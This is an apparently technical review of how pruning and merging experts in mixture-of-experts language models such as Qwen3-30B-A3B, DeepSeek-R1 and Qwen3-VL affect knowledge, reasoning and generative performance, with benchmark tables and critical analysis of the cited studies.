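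### Why the formula does not favour pruning

In the two-expert layer, deleting *j* leaves expert *i* to handle every token with a gate weight of 1. That is the same as a merge with α fixed at 1. For any α, the error in this layer is

$$\operatorname{Var}[r]+(\operatorname{mean}[r]-\alpha)^2$$

which comes to 0.16 + 0.25, or 0.41, when α is 1. The best fixed mixture of outputs has an error of 0.16 and can never do worse than deletion here, because deletion is one of the mixtures it could have chosen. Lasby and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is better in every case.

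The averages don't show how the errors are spread across tokens. Merging produces an error of 0.16 on every token, while deletion produces 0.01 on half of them and 0.81 on the other half. If later layers can tolerate an error of up to 0.2, merging does no harm and deletion ruins half the tokens. If they can tolerate only 0.1, merging ruins every token and deletion still ruins only half.

Real layers have other experts, and refill may bring in a good substitute for *j*. But suppose the same expert *k* always took *j*'s place, with the gate weight that *j* would have had. Deleting *j* would then be the same as merging *j* with *k* in a mixture that is all *k*, and the best mixture would again do at least as well. Refill gives deletion an advantage over merging when the router promotes different experts for different tokens. Say *j* stores the capitals of Europe and Asia, *k* also stores the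 European ones, and *m* the Asian ones. After *j* is deleted, the router could send each question to whichever expert stores the answer. A merge must put *j* in a single group, so if *j* joins *k*, questions about Asia go to a mixture of *j* and *k*, and *k* doesn't store those capitals. No merge of *j* with a single partner preserves everything *j* stored, even though all of it exists elsewhere in the layer.

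The formula also assumes that the experts' outputs are averaged, and averaging their weights gives a different result. Suppose expert *i* has one neuron that outputs "France" for Paris, and expert *j* has one that outputs "Japan" for Tokyo. Given Paris, the average of their outputs is half of "France". An expert with their averaged weights responds half as strongly to Paris, and its response is an equal blend of the two countries, so it outputs a quarter of "France" and a quarter of "Japan". In current models, where a neuron's coefficient is a product of two matches, the result would be roughly an eighth of each.

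*SLEM* (2026) points out that averaging experts' weights doesn't necessarily average what they compute, and merges compressed representations of the weights instead. *MergeMoE* (2025) treats the weighted average as one possible choice of three matrices that combine the experts. It keeps the average for two of them and fits the third to sample inputs to bring the merged expert's output closer to the original.

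But averaging weights can also preserve facts that the experts don't share. If each expert in the last example had a second, idle neuron in the position where the other expert stores its fact, the merged expert would output "France" for Paris and "Japan" for Tokyo, each at a quarter of its original strength and without the other mixed in. That might still be enough to rank the right answer first in a multiple-choice test. The experts would then survive the merge because they had unused neurons, even though they had no knowledge in common.

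The experts that merging methods group in Qwen3-30B-A3B are evidently not near-identical. Lasby and colleagues found that their weights were much further apart than a single expert's weights before and after instruction tuning, and that the experts within M-SMoE's groups remained far apart after alignment. They also plotted each expert's average output along the direction in which the experts differed most. In the first layer, the original experts ranged from about −0.4 to 1.0, and the half that remained after pruning still covered that range. The merged experts covered only about −0.2 to 0.3, and the range narrowed far more in late layers. Averaging identical experts wouldn't narrow the range, so the narrowing is evidence that the experts in a group computed different things.

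### Deleting the experts that contribute least

Since the formula doesn't settle the matter, the case for pruning rests mainly on experiments. Lasby and colleagues start from the damage done when expert *k* replaces expert *j*. The main part of it is the difference between *j*'s weighted output and *k*'s, which can't exceed

$$g_j\bigl(\lVert E_j\rVert+\lVert E_k\rVert\bigr)$$

as long as the replacement's gate weight is no larger than $g_j$. Which expert replaces *j* varies from token to token, so they drop $E_k$ and average the rest over $X_j$, the set of tokens for which the router selects *j*:

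$$S_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x)\rVert$$

REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores. It averages each expert's contribution only over the tokens routed to that expert, which protects rarely used specialists. For example, one expert might contribute 5 to one token in a thousand, and another might contribute 1 to one token in ten. A rule that averaged over all tokens would score them 0.005 and 0.1 and delete the specialist. REAP scores them 5 and 1, so it deletes the second.

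REAP's score for expert *j* doesn't measure whether another expert resembles *j*, so good results after pruning don't show that the deleted experts had copies.

### Multiple-choice and generative results

Lasby and colleagues compared REAP with both merging methods without training the models afterwards. For multiple choice, they used the same eight tests as Chen and colleagues. For these tests, all the methods used examples of programming instructions to choose or group the experts.

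| Multiple choice | Original | M-SMoE, 25% removed | HC-SMoE, 25% | REAP, 25% | M-SMoE, 50% | HC-SMoE, 50% | REAP, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.1 | 55.8 | 67.4 | 66.5 | 45.1 | 54.2 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 74.7 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 44.4 | 56.4 | 55.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 73.6 | 64.6 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 56.8 | 66.7 | 67.3 |

HC-SMoE did somewhat better than REAP on the two models with many small experts and slightly worse on Mixtral. With half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts removed, HC-SMoE kept 53% of the above-chance score and REAP kept 42%.

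Results on the generative tests were very different. The coding and mathematics scores are averages of several tests, and another language model graded the creative writing. For mathematics and writing, the methods used sample text from the same domain.

| Generative | Original | M-SMoE, 25% removed | HC-SMoE, 25% | REAP, 25% | M-SMoE, 50% | HC-SMoE, 50% | REAP, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
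| Qwen3, coding | 55.8 | 53.7 | 50.5 | 55.1 | 39.7 | 36.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3, mathematics | 88.7 | 88.6 | 84.9 | 88.8 | 83.1 | 72.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3, writing | 81.1 | 80.5 | 49.7 | 80.4 | 72.5 | 0.8 | 71.8 |
| GLM, coding | 58.0 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 28.4 | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| GLM, mathematics | 88.2 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 46.5 | 70.0 | 85.7 |
| GLM, writing | 83.9 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 83.1 | 39.1 | 59.3 | 75.4 |

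With half the experts removed, REAP kept 97% of Qwen3's coding score, while the merging methods kept 71% and 65%. REAP also scaled to much larger models. Removing half of Kimi K2's experts lowered its coding score only from 63.1 to 62.4.

A merged model can thus do better than a pruned one at picking answers but much worse at writing them. Lasby and colleagues suggest that an average expert is good enough for comparing a few options. They also found that the merged models' predictions drifted from the original's faster as the text grew longer, which fits with small errors accumulating. HC-SMoE's writing score of 0.8 on Qwen3 suggests the merged model can barely write, so the score is a poor measure of how many facts the merged experts shared.

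The most successful merge in the table is M-SMoE's on Qwen3 with a quarter of the experts removed, which lowered the mathematics score by 0.1 points. But deleting the least-used quarter gave 88.8, slightly more than the original. If the model didn't need those experts for the test, merging them into others without loss is no evidence of shared knowledge. With half removed, deleting the least-used experts scored 86.5 in mathematics and 45.2 in coding, compared with M-SMoE's 83.1 and 39.7. Averaging experts generally gave worse results than keeping only the busy ones, unaltered, though M-SMoE did better on Qwen3's writing, by 72.5 to 67.7. The comparison is not exact, because M-SMoE lets the number of experts vary between layers.

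Whether pruning or merging works better also depends on the calibration data. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated with C4 instead of programming examples, HC-SMoE beat REAP at coding in five of six comparisons over three models. On Qwen3 with half the experts removed, HC-SMoE scored 44.9 in coding and REAP scored 21.7. With a quarter removed, HC-SMoE led in coding by 52.9 to 50.8 but trailed in multiple choice by 64.1 to 70.2, the opposite of the usual pattern. M-SMoE and the two simpler pruning rules scored zero in coding. Methods that evaluate experts by when the router selects them on ordinary web text may discard the ones needed for code. HC-SMoE runs every expert on every token when it forms its groups, which may be why it scored better.

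### Merging and deleting the same experts

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of averaging, because the methods also pick different experts. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) comes much closer by comparing REAP with REAM, a newer merging method that uses REAP's scores. REAM keeps the highest-scoring experts and averages the rest into them, whereas REAP deletes the rest. The two methods therefore keep almost the same experts.

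REAM also removes the absorbed experts from the router and doesn't add gate weights together. Each centre keeps its own router score, so the router can still control the surviving experts independently. If the loss of that control were the main problem with merging, REAM should do about as well as REAP.

Rasymas and Kvedaras, who work at the web-hosting company Hostinger, tested the methods on five of the company's own tasks, in up to 35 languages. Three tasks need only short answers, such as a product category. The other two are writing a short description of a web address and writing a complete marketing email in HTML. The table shows the percentage of its original score that a newer version of Qwen3-30B-A3B retained.

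| | REAP, 25% removed | REAM, 25% | REAP, 50% | REAM, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three short-answer tasks | 101.5 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| Two writing tasks | 93.6 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 51.8 |

Across two models and both levels of removal, REAP did significantly better than REAM in 16 of 20 comparisons, and REAM did significantly better in two. The models retained more of their performance on writing tasks after REAP deleted half the experts than after REAM merged away a quarter.

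This gap is surprisingly large given how few experts REAM alters. When a quarter of the 128 experts in each layer are removed, 96 remain as centres and the other 32 are merged into them. The highest-scoring centre absorbs the experts most similar to it until its group has 16 members, then the next centre does the same, so two centres absorb 15 experts each and a third absorbs the remaining two. The other 93 experts are the same as in the pruned model, apart from slight differences in which ones the two methods keep. Nearly all of the extra damage must therefore come from changing the three highest-scoring experts in each layer, which are probably the worst ones to change. If a layer has a super expert, it could well be one of these three, and diluting its output might disturb the whole model.

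Failures such as invalid formatting, broken page layouts and text that never ended accounted for 90% to 95% of each significant loss on the email task, so most of the damage was not an obvious loss of knowledge. Rasymas and Kvedaras used their own adaptation of REAM's code and compressed each model only once per setting, so another calibration sample could give a different gap.

Other comparisons found much smaller differences. According to Rasymas and Kvedaras, REAM's developers reported slightly higher generative scores for REAM than for REAP on the same Qwen3 model with a quarter of the experts removed, using the best of ten calibration mixtures. *Beyond Global Routing Aggregation* (2026) reports the two methods within a point of each other on DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, a small model that also processes images. But it describes REAM as removing low-scoring experts without merging their weights,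 so its comparison may not test merging.

### What a successful or failed merge implies

A successful merge is evidence of duplicated knowledge only if the model was using what the absorbed expert knew. Deleting that expert should make the model worse at factual questions the expert helps to answer. Merging it should prevent this damage without further training, and merging it with random partners should not. Even then, the merged expert might have had enough spare neurons to hold two different sets of facts. None of the merges in these experiments meets all of these conditions. M-SMoE's original result looks the most impressive, but on three of four tasks it held up even when experts were grouped at random.

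A failed merge is even weaker evidence. The averaged expert may be unable to replace the originals because they held different knowledge. But merging can also fail when the experts are exact copies with their neurons in a different order, or when all of one expert's facts are duplicated but split between two other experts. The poor results of merging at 50% therefore count against the idea that most experts have an interchangeable copy, but they don't rule out copies of individual facts.

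A cleaner test of whether expert *i* holds a usable copy of the knowledge in expert *j* would leave the weights unchanged. One could send *j*'s tokens to *i*, with *j*'s gate weights, and test the model on facts stored in *j*. If *i* has the copy, the model should answer correctly without merging, and averaging the experts' weights could only make its answers worse.

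## Removing experts chosen by domain

If a model keeps its knowledge of chemistry in a few particular experts, deleting them should make it worse at chemistry without affecting its programming. An early sign of this kind of specialization came from translation. In *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2023) pruned a Meta model that translates between about 200 languages, keeping only the experts that mattered most for the source and target languages. They could remove up to 80% of the experts with little loss in translation quality. But languages differ in nearly every word, so a router can easily distinguish them. Mathematics, science and code share much more, so it is less obvious that each has its own experts.

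### Mathematics, code and science in DeepSeek-R1

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, looked for such experts in DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has a shared expert, which the study left unchanged, and 256 other experts, from which the router selects eight per token.

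They ran the model on mathematics problems from AIME, graduate-level science questions with four options from GPQA, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For each domain, they ranked the experts in each layer by the sum of the gate weights each expert received. They then deleted the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one domain but not for either of the others.

| Experts deleted | AIME24 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
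|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.08 | 70.91 | 63.32 |
| Mathematics only | 67.33 | 69.19 | 65.27 |
| Code only | 78.67 | 71.72 | 55.68 |
| Science only | 79.33 | 59.09 | 61.07 |

Deleting the mathematics experts lowered the AIME24 score by 9.75 points, and deleting the science experts lowered the GPQA score by 11.82. The paper reports that deleting the code experts lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 6.64 points, but the printed scores before and after deletion differ by 7.64. The larger figure is probably right, because the score after deletion, 55.68, corresponds to a whole number of solved problems and a score one point higher would not. No score outside the deleted domain fell by more than 2.25 points.

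This is a double dissociation, meaning that of two tasks, removing A harms only the first and removing B harms only the second. If Dong and colleagues had deleted only the mathematics experts, AIME24 might have fallen furthest just because long mathematical solutions are easily disrupted. But deleting the science experts lowered the GPQA score by nearly 12 points without lowering the AIME24 score, so that explanation can't account for both results. General damage to the model can't explain them either, because deleting a set of experts that did more general damage should lower both scores further. The same reasoning holds for mathematics and code, and for code and science.

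The losses look smaller when counted in questions, because the test sets are small. AIME24 has 30 problems, the GPQA test has 198, and the LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a set of 167.

| Test | Solved by the intact model | Solved without the domain's own experts | Loss | Largest loss from deleting another domain's experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 23.1 | 20.2 | 2.9 | none |
| GPQA | 140.4 | 117 | 23.4 | 3.4 |
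| LiveCodeBench | 105.7 | 93 | 12.7 | 3.7 |

The fractions come from averaging over several runs. Dong and colleagues state that they ran most tests five times, but all six scores of the pruned models on GPQA and LiveCodeBench correspond to whole numbers of questions, as single runs would produce. If they were single runs, the losses could vary by chance with a standard deviation of up to about 7.5 questions on GPQA and 7 on LiveCodeBench. On AIME24, the standard deviation is at most about 1.2 questions. The loss on GPQA is far too large to be chance, and the loss on AIME24 probably is too, but the loss on LiveCodeBench is less certain.

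### What the experiment leaves open

Dong and colleagues don't state how many experts they deleted. If the three rankings were unrelated, about one expert in eight, or 32 per layer, would rank in the top half for mathematics and the bottom half for both code and science. The more closely the rankings agree, the fewer experts the rule selects. The three deleted sets may also have differed in size, which could explain why GPQA lost the most.

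They also didn't delete random sets of the same size. They did keep a random half of the experts in each layer, which reduced AIME24 to 8.33, LiveCodeBench to 20.96 and GPQA to 34.95, but that almost certainly removed many more experts. The three deletions partly serve as controls for one another. Deleting the code experts did not lower the AIME24 score, so removing a similar number of experts is not enough by itself to cause the mathematics loss.

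A random set would still be an imperfect control, because the selection rule partly determines the result. Mathematics-only experts are defined as those that rank higher on mathematical text than on code or science. Deleting them probably changes the layers' outputs more for mathematical tokens than for others, so the mathematics score could fall further even if every expert held an arbitrary mixture of content. A better control would delete other experts that have the same total gate weight on mathematical text but also rank highly for code. If the AIME24 score fell just as far, the mathematics-only experts would be no more important to mathematics than their gate weights imply.

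The result also depends on the score used to rank the experts. Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with the score from their own pruning method, EASY-EP. For each token, EASY-EP multiplies an expert's gate weight by the size of its output and by how much the selected experts together change the direction of the token's hidden state. An expert scores highly if it contributes a lot to tokens that the layer changes a lot.

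| Deleted domain | Loss on its own test, ranked by gate weight | Loss on its own test, ranked by EASY-EP |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.75 | 4.41 |
| Code | 7.64 | 1.05 |
| Science | 11.82 | 12.68 |

With this ranking, the code loss amounts to fewer than two problems and the mathematics loss to little more than one. The paper prints the mathematics loss as 3.41, which again doesn't match the scores. Dong and colleagues suggest that the losses shrank because the top experts of different domains overlap more under EASY-EP, so the rule deleted fewer of them. If so, the experts that contribute most to the result tend to be shared by several domains, even though those with the most gate weight often differ between domains.

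Only the science loss persisted under both rankings. But the researchers chose the science experts using GPQA's main set, which includes the 198 test questions, so the selection may fit this test more closely than science in general.

### How calibration text decides which experts survive

Domain pruning usually keeps the experts that score highest on calibration text from one domain and deletes the rest, so the choice of text determines which abilities the model loses. Dong and colleagues kept half of DeepSeek-R1's experts using EASY-EP, with 25 sample problems per domain and the model's own solutions as calibration data. The last row of the table shows a model pruned using expert scores averaged across six domains. USMLE consists of medical licensing questions, and AgentBench-OS consists of tasks to carry out on a computer.

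| Calibration domain | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | USMLE | AgentBench-OS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 77.08 | 63.32 | 70.91 | 92.66 | 40.51 |
| Mathematics | 79.17 | 46.11 | 46.91 | 46.43 | 3.47 |
| Code | 38.00 | 61.11 | 39.90 | 41.79 | 15.97 |
| Science | 64.64 | 53.59 | 70.12 | 75.88 | 4.17 |
| Six domains | 75.94 | 57.63 | 70.36 | 91.20 | 34.17 |

Each specialized model kept nearly all of its score in its own domain and lost heavily elsewhere, but the losses were uneven. The model pruned for science kept 84% of its mathematics score, while the model pruned for mathematics kept only 48% of its above-chance score in science. Science problems often need calculation, so running the model on them would also identify experts that mathematics needs, whereas competition mathematics involves hardly any chemistry.

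The six-domain model had just as many experts deleted, yet it scored within about a point of the intact model on AIME24 and GPQA. Half the model must therefore be enough to hold the experts essential for mathematics and science, along with most of those needed for medicine and code. The model did worse in finance, where its score on a Chinese test of financial knowledge fell from 82.10 to 57.95.

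The form of the text matters as well as its subject. Dong and colleagues also pruned DeepSeek-R1 with other kinds of calibration data:

| Calibration data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with the model's own full responses | 79.17 | 61.11 | 70.12 |
| Problems only | 66.00 | 50.90 | 70.81 |
| Ordinary training text from the same domain | 29.33 | 38.32 | 66.16 |
| General web pages | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28.92 |

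The model calibrated on ordinary mathematical text solved fewer than half as many AIME24 problems as the one calibrated on worked solutions. Any mathematical text should be enough to identify experts that simply hold mathematical knowledge, so many of the experts that AIME24 depends on seem to matter for writing out a solution. On GPQA, the subject of the calibration text mattered much more than its form, since using ordinary scientific text lowered the score by only about four points. On all three tests, calibrating on general web pages gave lower scores than keeping a random half of the experts.

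The pruning method *OMP-MoE* gives a similar picture for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It builds up the set of experts to keep one at a time, always adding the expert whose weighted output brings the running total closest to the full layer's output on the calibration text. With half the experts deleted, *OMP-MoE* reports these scores:

| Test | Intact model | General calibration (Wikipedia) | Calibration from the test's own domain |
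|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 53.1 | 89.8 |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 93.3 | – | 89.6 |

Changing the calibration text from Wikipedia to mathematics raised the GSM8K score by almost 37 points, or about 480 of 1,319 problems. Lu and colleagues got a much smaller gain from calibrating Mixtral on MATH. The loss on HumanEval was only six problems out of 164. REAP and EASY-EP came within a point of *OMP-MoE* on GSM8K when calibrated on the same mathematical text, and within about two and a half points on HumanEval when calibrated on the same code, so the choice of method mattered little with suitable text. Half the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B hold no knowledge necessary for GSM8K that the other half lacks. But the GSM8K and HumanEval scores come from two differently pruned models, so they don't show that any one half of the experts can do both tasks.

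### When general text works well

The choice of calibration text mattered much less in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026). Salim, Wu and colleagues pruned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, using Lu and colleagues' method of matching each layer's output. Calibrating on MATH gave 40.8 on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, and 58.5 on MMLU. Calibrating on C4 gave 38.9 on MathQA and 61.7 on MMLU. Each kind of text did better on the test it resembled, but only by 1.9 points on MathQA and 3.2 on MMLU.

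Both pruned models also beat the intact one, which scored 36.5 and 56.3. Deleting experts can't add knowledge, so the gain must have another cause. Perhaps the pruned models became better at answering in the test's format. A difference of two or three points between calibration sets could have a similar cause, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much mathematics each set of experts holds.

In every MMLU subject group, Salim and colleagues found that keeping about three quarters of the experts worked best and keeping about half roughly matched the intact model. They suggest that redundancy may be a general property of the model's design rather than specific to any subject. They also point out that general calibration text favours general-purpose experts, which could hide differences between subjects.

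English calibration text worked for all seven languages tested as long as only a moderate number of experts were deleted. With heavier pruning, the results got worse faster when the calibration and test languages differed. The experts of a general language model may be less tied to particular languages than those of NLLB-200, at least for the knowledge and reasoning questions in this study.

By contrast, *Mosaic Pruning* warns in its abstract of catastrophic losses in other domains when a single general-purpose text collection guides the pruning. Dong and colleagues' model calibrated on web pages, for example, solved no AIME24 problems. Differences between the models and between the tests may explain some of this disagreement. DeepSeek-R1 had to write long solutions, while MathQA and MMLU only require choosing an option.

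### Experts that images use but vision doesn't need

An expert may run mostly for one kind of input without the model needing it to process that input. The clearest evidence comes from *Lit Up but Not Needed*, the 2026 study of models that process both images and text. Its rule for selecting experts is much like Dong and colleagues'. An expert counts as vision-exclusive if its share of the router's selections for image tokens is above average and more than ten times its share for text tokens.

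In Qwen3-VL, 727 of the 6,144 experts met this definition, and they received about a quarter of all selections for image tokens. The researchers removed all of them and let other experts take their places. On the eight main visual tests, no score fell by more than 2.5 points. The largest loss on any test was 8.3 points, in recognizing simple shapes drawn with text characters, but that test had only 48 items, and removing random sets of the same size lowered the score by 7.2 points. On five of the main tests, removing random sets lowered scores by 2.4 points on average, more than removing the vision-exclusive experts did.

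The model did need the experts that served both images and text. In Gemma-4, removing 396 of these dual-use experts lowered performance by 13.5 points on average, compared with 1.0 for the 123 vision-exclusive ones. But there were three times as many dual-use experts, and they received far more of the image tokens, so the gap exaggerates how much more each one mattered.

Qwen3-VL allows a fairer comparison. The researchers took the 16 experts that image tokens used most in each layer and split them into 344 vision-exclusive and 424 dual-use experts. The two groups received nearly equal shares of the image-token selections, 16.5% and 17.7%. Removing the vision-exclusive group lowered the average score on eight visual tests by 0.7 points, while removing the dual-use group lowered it by 31.5.

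To find out why, the researchers removed the dual-use experts only for image tokens, or only for text tokens, which include the question and the answer. Removing them for image tokens lowered the score by 1.0 point, and removing them for text tokens lowered it by 30.0. Scores on ARC-Easy, which has no images, also fell by 22 points. These experts therefore seem to help process questions and answers in general, so removing them lowers scores on vision tests, which also contain questions and answers.

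Switching off every routed expert for image tokens lowered Qwen3-VL's average score on five tests by only 3.0 points, while doing the same for text tokens lowered it by 45.0. Without experts for image tokens, its score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, fell by 11.7 points. Gemma-4 lost 25.5 points when all its experts were switched off for image tokens, but switching off only its vision-exclusive experts did little harm.

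In Qwen3-VL, those experts process detailed parts of the image, and their outputs are about as large as those of other experts. The researchers think the models have so many of them because training pushes the router to spread its work evenly. Kimi-VL, the third model in the study, does this by adjusting each expert's router score. Without the adjustment, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, and no test score changed by more than 5 points. Evidently, an expert can specialize in one kind of input because the router has to send the tokens somewhere, rather than because the expert holds anything that only that input requires.

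In DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, deleting domain-only experts did cause selective harm. One likely reason is that image tokens are only input, whereas a mathematics expert in DeepSeek-R1 probably runs mostly while the model is writing its solution, when an error can carry over into the answer. The tests could also contribute, since most of the visual tests depend on a single answer token, which gives small disturbances little chance to accumulate.

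### What a domain loss can mean

Missing facts are the most natural explanation for the loss in science. The loss was the largest and appeared under both rankings, and scientific text of almost any form identified the important experts. But GPQA questions also take several steps of reasoning, and an overall score doesn't show which step failed. It would help to know whether the roughly 23 lost questions clustered in one field, such as organic chemistry, and whether the model could still state the facts they require. Switching off experts separately for individual facts, as Bandarkar and colleagues do, tests this explanation more directly.

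AIME24 is less likely to reveal missing facts. Its problems use school mathematics, and the model still solved about 20 of the 30 without its mathematics-only experts, so it can't have lost the basic rules. It may have become worse at choosing a method or carrying it out, though the change at each step could be tiny. If a solution takes 10,000 tokens, one additional fatal error every 74,000 tokens would be enough to lower the score from 77.08 to 67.33.

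Vocabulary and format could account for much of the loss in coding performance. Mixtral's router repeatedly sends indentation to the same experts, and some of DeepSeek-R1's code experts may also handle brackets or indentation without storing anything about algorithms. Asking the pruned model to explain an algorithm in plain English would test this. If it still could, the deleted experts would mainly have helped it write valid code.

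Removing mathematics-only experts makes the router use substitutes, most often on mathematical text, and this disruption could also cause a selective loss in mathematics by itself. Researchers disagree about what makes a router choose an expert. According to the review in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, some studies find that routing in large models reflects meaning. Others find that one stable group of experts serves every domain, or that the choice follows the geometry of the hidden states rather than the subject.

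Without its domain-only experts, DeepSeek-R1 kept 87% of its score in mathematics, 88% in code and 74% of its above-chance score in science. The rest of the model may duplicate the knowledge in those experts, or the experts may have held only a small part of what each domain requires. The experiment can't show which, because its rule spared every expert that ranked highly in more than one domain. Those shared experts could hold most of a model's knowledge of science, and deleting them would probably have damaged mathematics and code too.

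## Which suffers more, factual knowledge or reasoning

Deleting DeepSeek-R1's domain-specific experts reduced performance more in science than in mathematics or code, which could mean that pruning destroys factual knowledge more easily than reasoning ability. Several studies of other models also suggest this. But when researchers keep every expert and run fewer of them per token, scores in mathematics and programming seem to fall much further than scores on knowledge questions.

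No test cleanly separates knowledge from reasoning; GPQA, for example, requires both. Researchers usually treat MMLU and similar multiple-choice tests as measures of knowledge, and mathematics and programming tests as measures of reasoning, so they are often also comparing short answers with long ones.

### Pruned models that lose knowledge first

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of removing a quarter of the neurons in GLM-4.7-Flash's experts in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. One method removed whole experts using REAP, which ranks experts by gate weight and output size. The other removed individual neurons, taking more from some experts than from others. The model with whole experts removed scored 61.62 on MMLU and 55.44 on CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, while the model with individual neurons removed scored 69.37 and 68.08.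 On the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, the two models scored within 1.2 points of each other.

REAP kept 86% of the original model's raw score on question-answering tests but 96% on average across all 13 tests. It must therefore have lost little or nothing on the tests that require longer written answers.

*When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (Kapusuzoglu, Pryor et al., 2026) reports a similar imbalance in gpt-oss-20b. After REAP deleted a quarter of the experts, the model solved 22 of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, compared with 23 before. But its GPQA score fell from 64.47 to 47.72, which means it kept only 58% of its margin above chance. The model could write out its reasoning on both tests, so the GPQA loss doesn't come from having to pick an answer in a single step.

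One of the failures was on a graduate-level electrostatics problem. Both the original and the pruned model correctly set up the method of images, which replaces a conducting surface with an imaginary charge that produces the same field. The pruned model then left out a factor of one half in the energy and chose the wrong formula. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues present this as the model losing a specific physical concept but keeping the general technique. That is plausible, but a physicist can also derive the factor instead of recalling it, so a reasoning error would produce the same answer. Asking the pruned model directly about the energy of a charge near a conductor would help distinguish the two explanations.

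The largest loss of apparent knowledge is in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model with 64 experts per layer. In *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) computed each expert's average output and measured how many independent directions these averages effectively cover. The number was never more than about 65% of the number of experts, which they took as a sign of redundancy. One of their pruning methods, PEEP, therefore keeps the experts whose average outputs together cover as much of the original range as possible. With half the experts deleted, it gave these scores:

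| Test | Original | Half deleted | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 77.7 | 61.7 | 70% |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.0 | 36.8 | 56% |
| MMLU | 55.5 | 28.1 | 10% |
| GSM8K | 40.8 | 23.4 | 57% |

The five other methods in the study left MMLU scores between 24.0 and 26.8, about what guessing would give. The pruned model kept over half its arithmetic, and its near-total loss on MMLU may reflect a lost ability to match an answer to its letter rather than lost knowledge. ARC-Challenge also tests knowledge but doesn't require that matching, as MMLU usually does, and the model kept 56% of its above-chance performance there. Deleting half the experts did great damage even when the method tried to preserve the range, which is also evidence against treating the average outputs as a measure of duplicated knowledge.

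Ordinary scores can also miss factual errors. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) pruned four models using biomedical instructions as calibration data. Three other language models then judged whether the models' summaries of medical research were faithful to the source text. With half its experts deleted by EASY-EP, gpt-oss-20b kept 96.9% of its score on biomedical writing tasks. But the judges found unsupported content in 17.3% of its summaries on one test, up from 10.5% with three eighths of the experts deleted. For NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, the rate rose from 20.1% before pruning to 44.7% with half the experts deleted.

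Most of these errors are poor evidence of lost knowledge, because the model was given the source text. In one summary, a version of Qwen3 missing a quarter of its experts wrote "mg/ml" when it only had to copy "ng/ml" from the source.

Another of the study's tests, which pairs a medical question with a randomly chosen suggested answer, comes closer to measuring recall. As Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted more experts, accuracy fell earlier on this test than on tests of recognizing a nonsensical question or rejecting a list of wrong options. They suggest that precise recall depends on particular experts, while the simpler tests draw on broad matching that many experts share. But deleting experts might also make the model more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, even if it still has the fact. Asking the same questions without a suggestion would show how much of the drop comes from lost facts.

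### Running two experts instead of eight

In *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) removed no experts from the models. They let the router rank the experts as usual but ran only the highest-ranked few, scaling up their gate weights to compensate. Running about two thirds of the usual number preserved 98.8% of the original scores on average across nine models.

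Much deeper cuts hurt mathematics and programming most. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran two experts per token instead of eight, it kept 60.4% of its score on four multiple-choice tests of scientific and common-sense knowledge, but only 13.5% on five tests of mathematics and programming. In eight of the nine models, mathematics and programming suffered most at the tightest settings. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can keep much of what it knows but lose the ability to use it in a long solution.

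Pruning removes an expert's weights for every token, but the router selects other experts in its place, so a model that ran eight experts per token still runs eight. Running fewer experts per token keeps all the weights in the model, and an expert ranked too low to run for one token can still run for another.

The results poorly fit one possible explanation for the conflict, which is that knowledge depends mainly on how much the model stores and reasoning on how much it computes for each token. If that were true, pruning would harm knowledge, and running fewer experts would harm reasoning.

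### What remains after correcting for guessing

The 60.4% includes points the model would get by guessing, which would average about 31 on the four knowledge tests. The intact Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 62.75, so with two experts it must have averaged about 37.9, keeping only 21% of its original score above chance. After this correction for guessing, the gap between knowledge and mathematics shrinks from 47 percentage points to about 8.

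At less extreme settings, correcting for guessing can reverse the order. The table gives retention for the four models whose individual test scores Chen and colleagues report at these settings, and also includes the two-expert result. Mathematics and code scores need no correction because guesses on those tests are almost never right.

| Model and experts run | Knowledge, raw | Knowledge, corrected | ARC tests only, corrected | Mathematics and code |
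|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, 2 of 4 | 97% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, 4 of 10 | 90% | 82% | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3 of 8 | 80% | 61% | 69% | 74% |
| Ling-lite-1.5, 2 of 6 | 77% | 54% | 63% | 58% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 2 of 8 | 60% | 21% | – | 14% |

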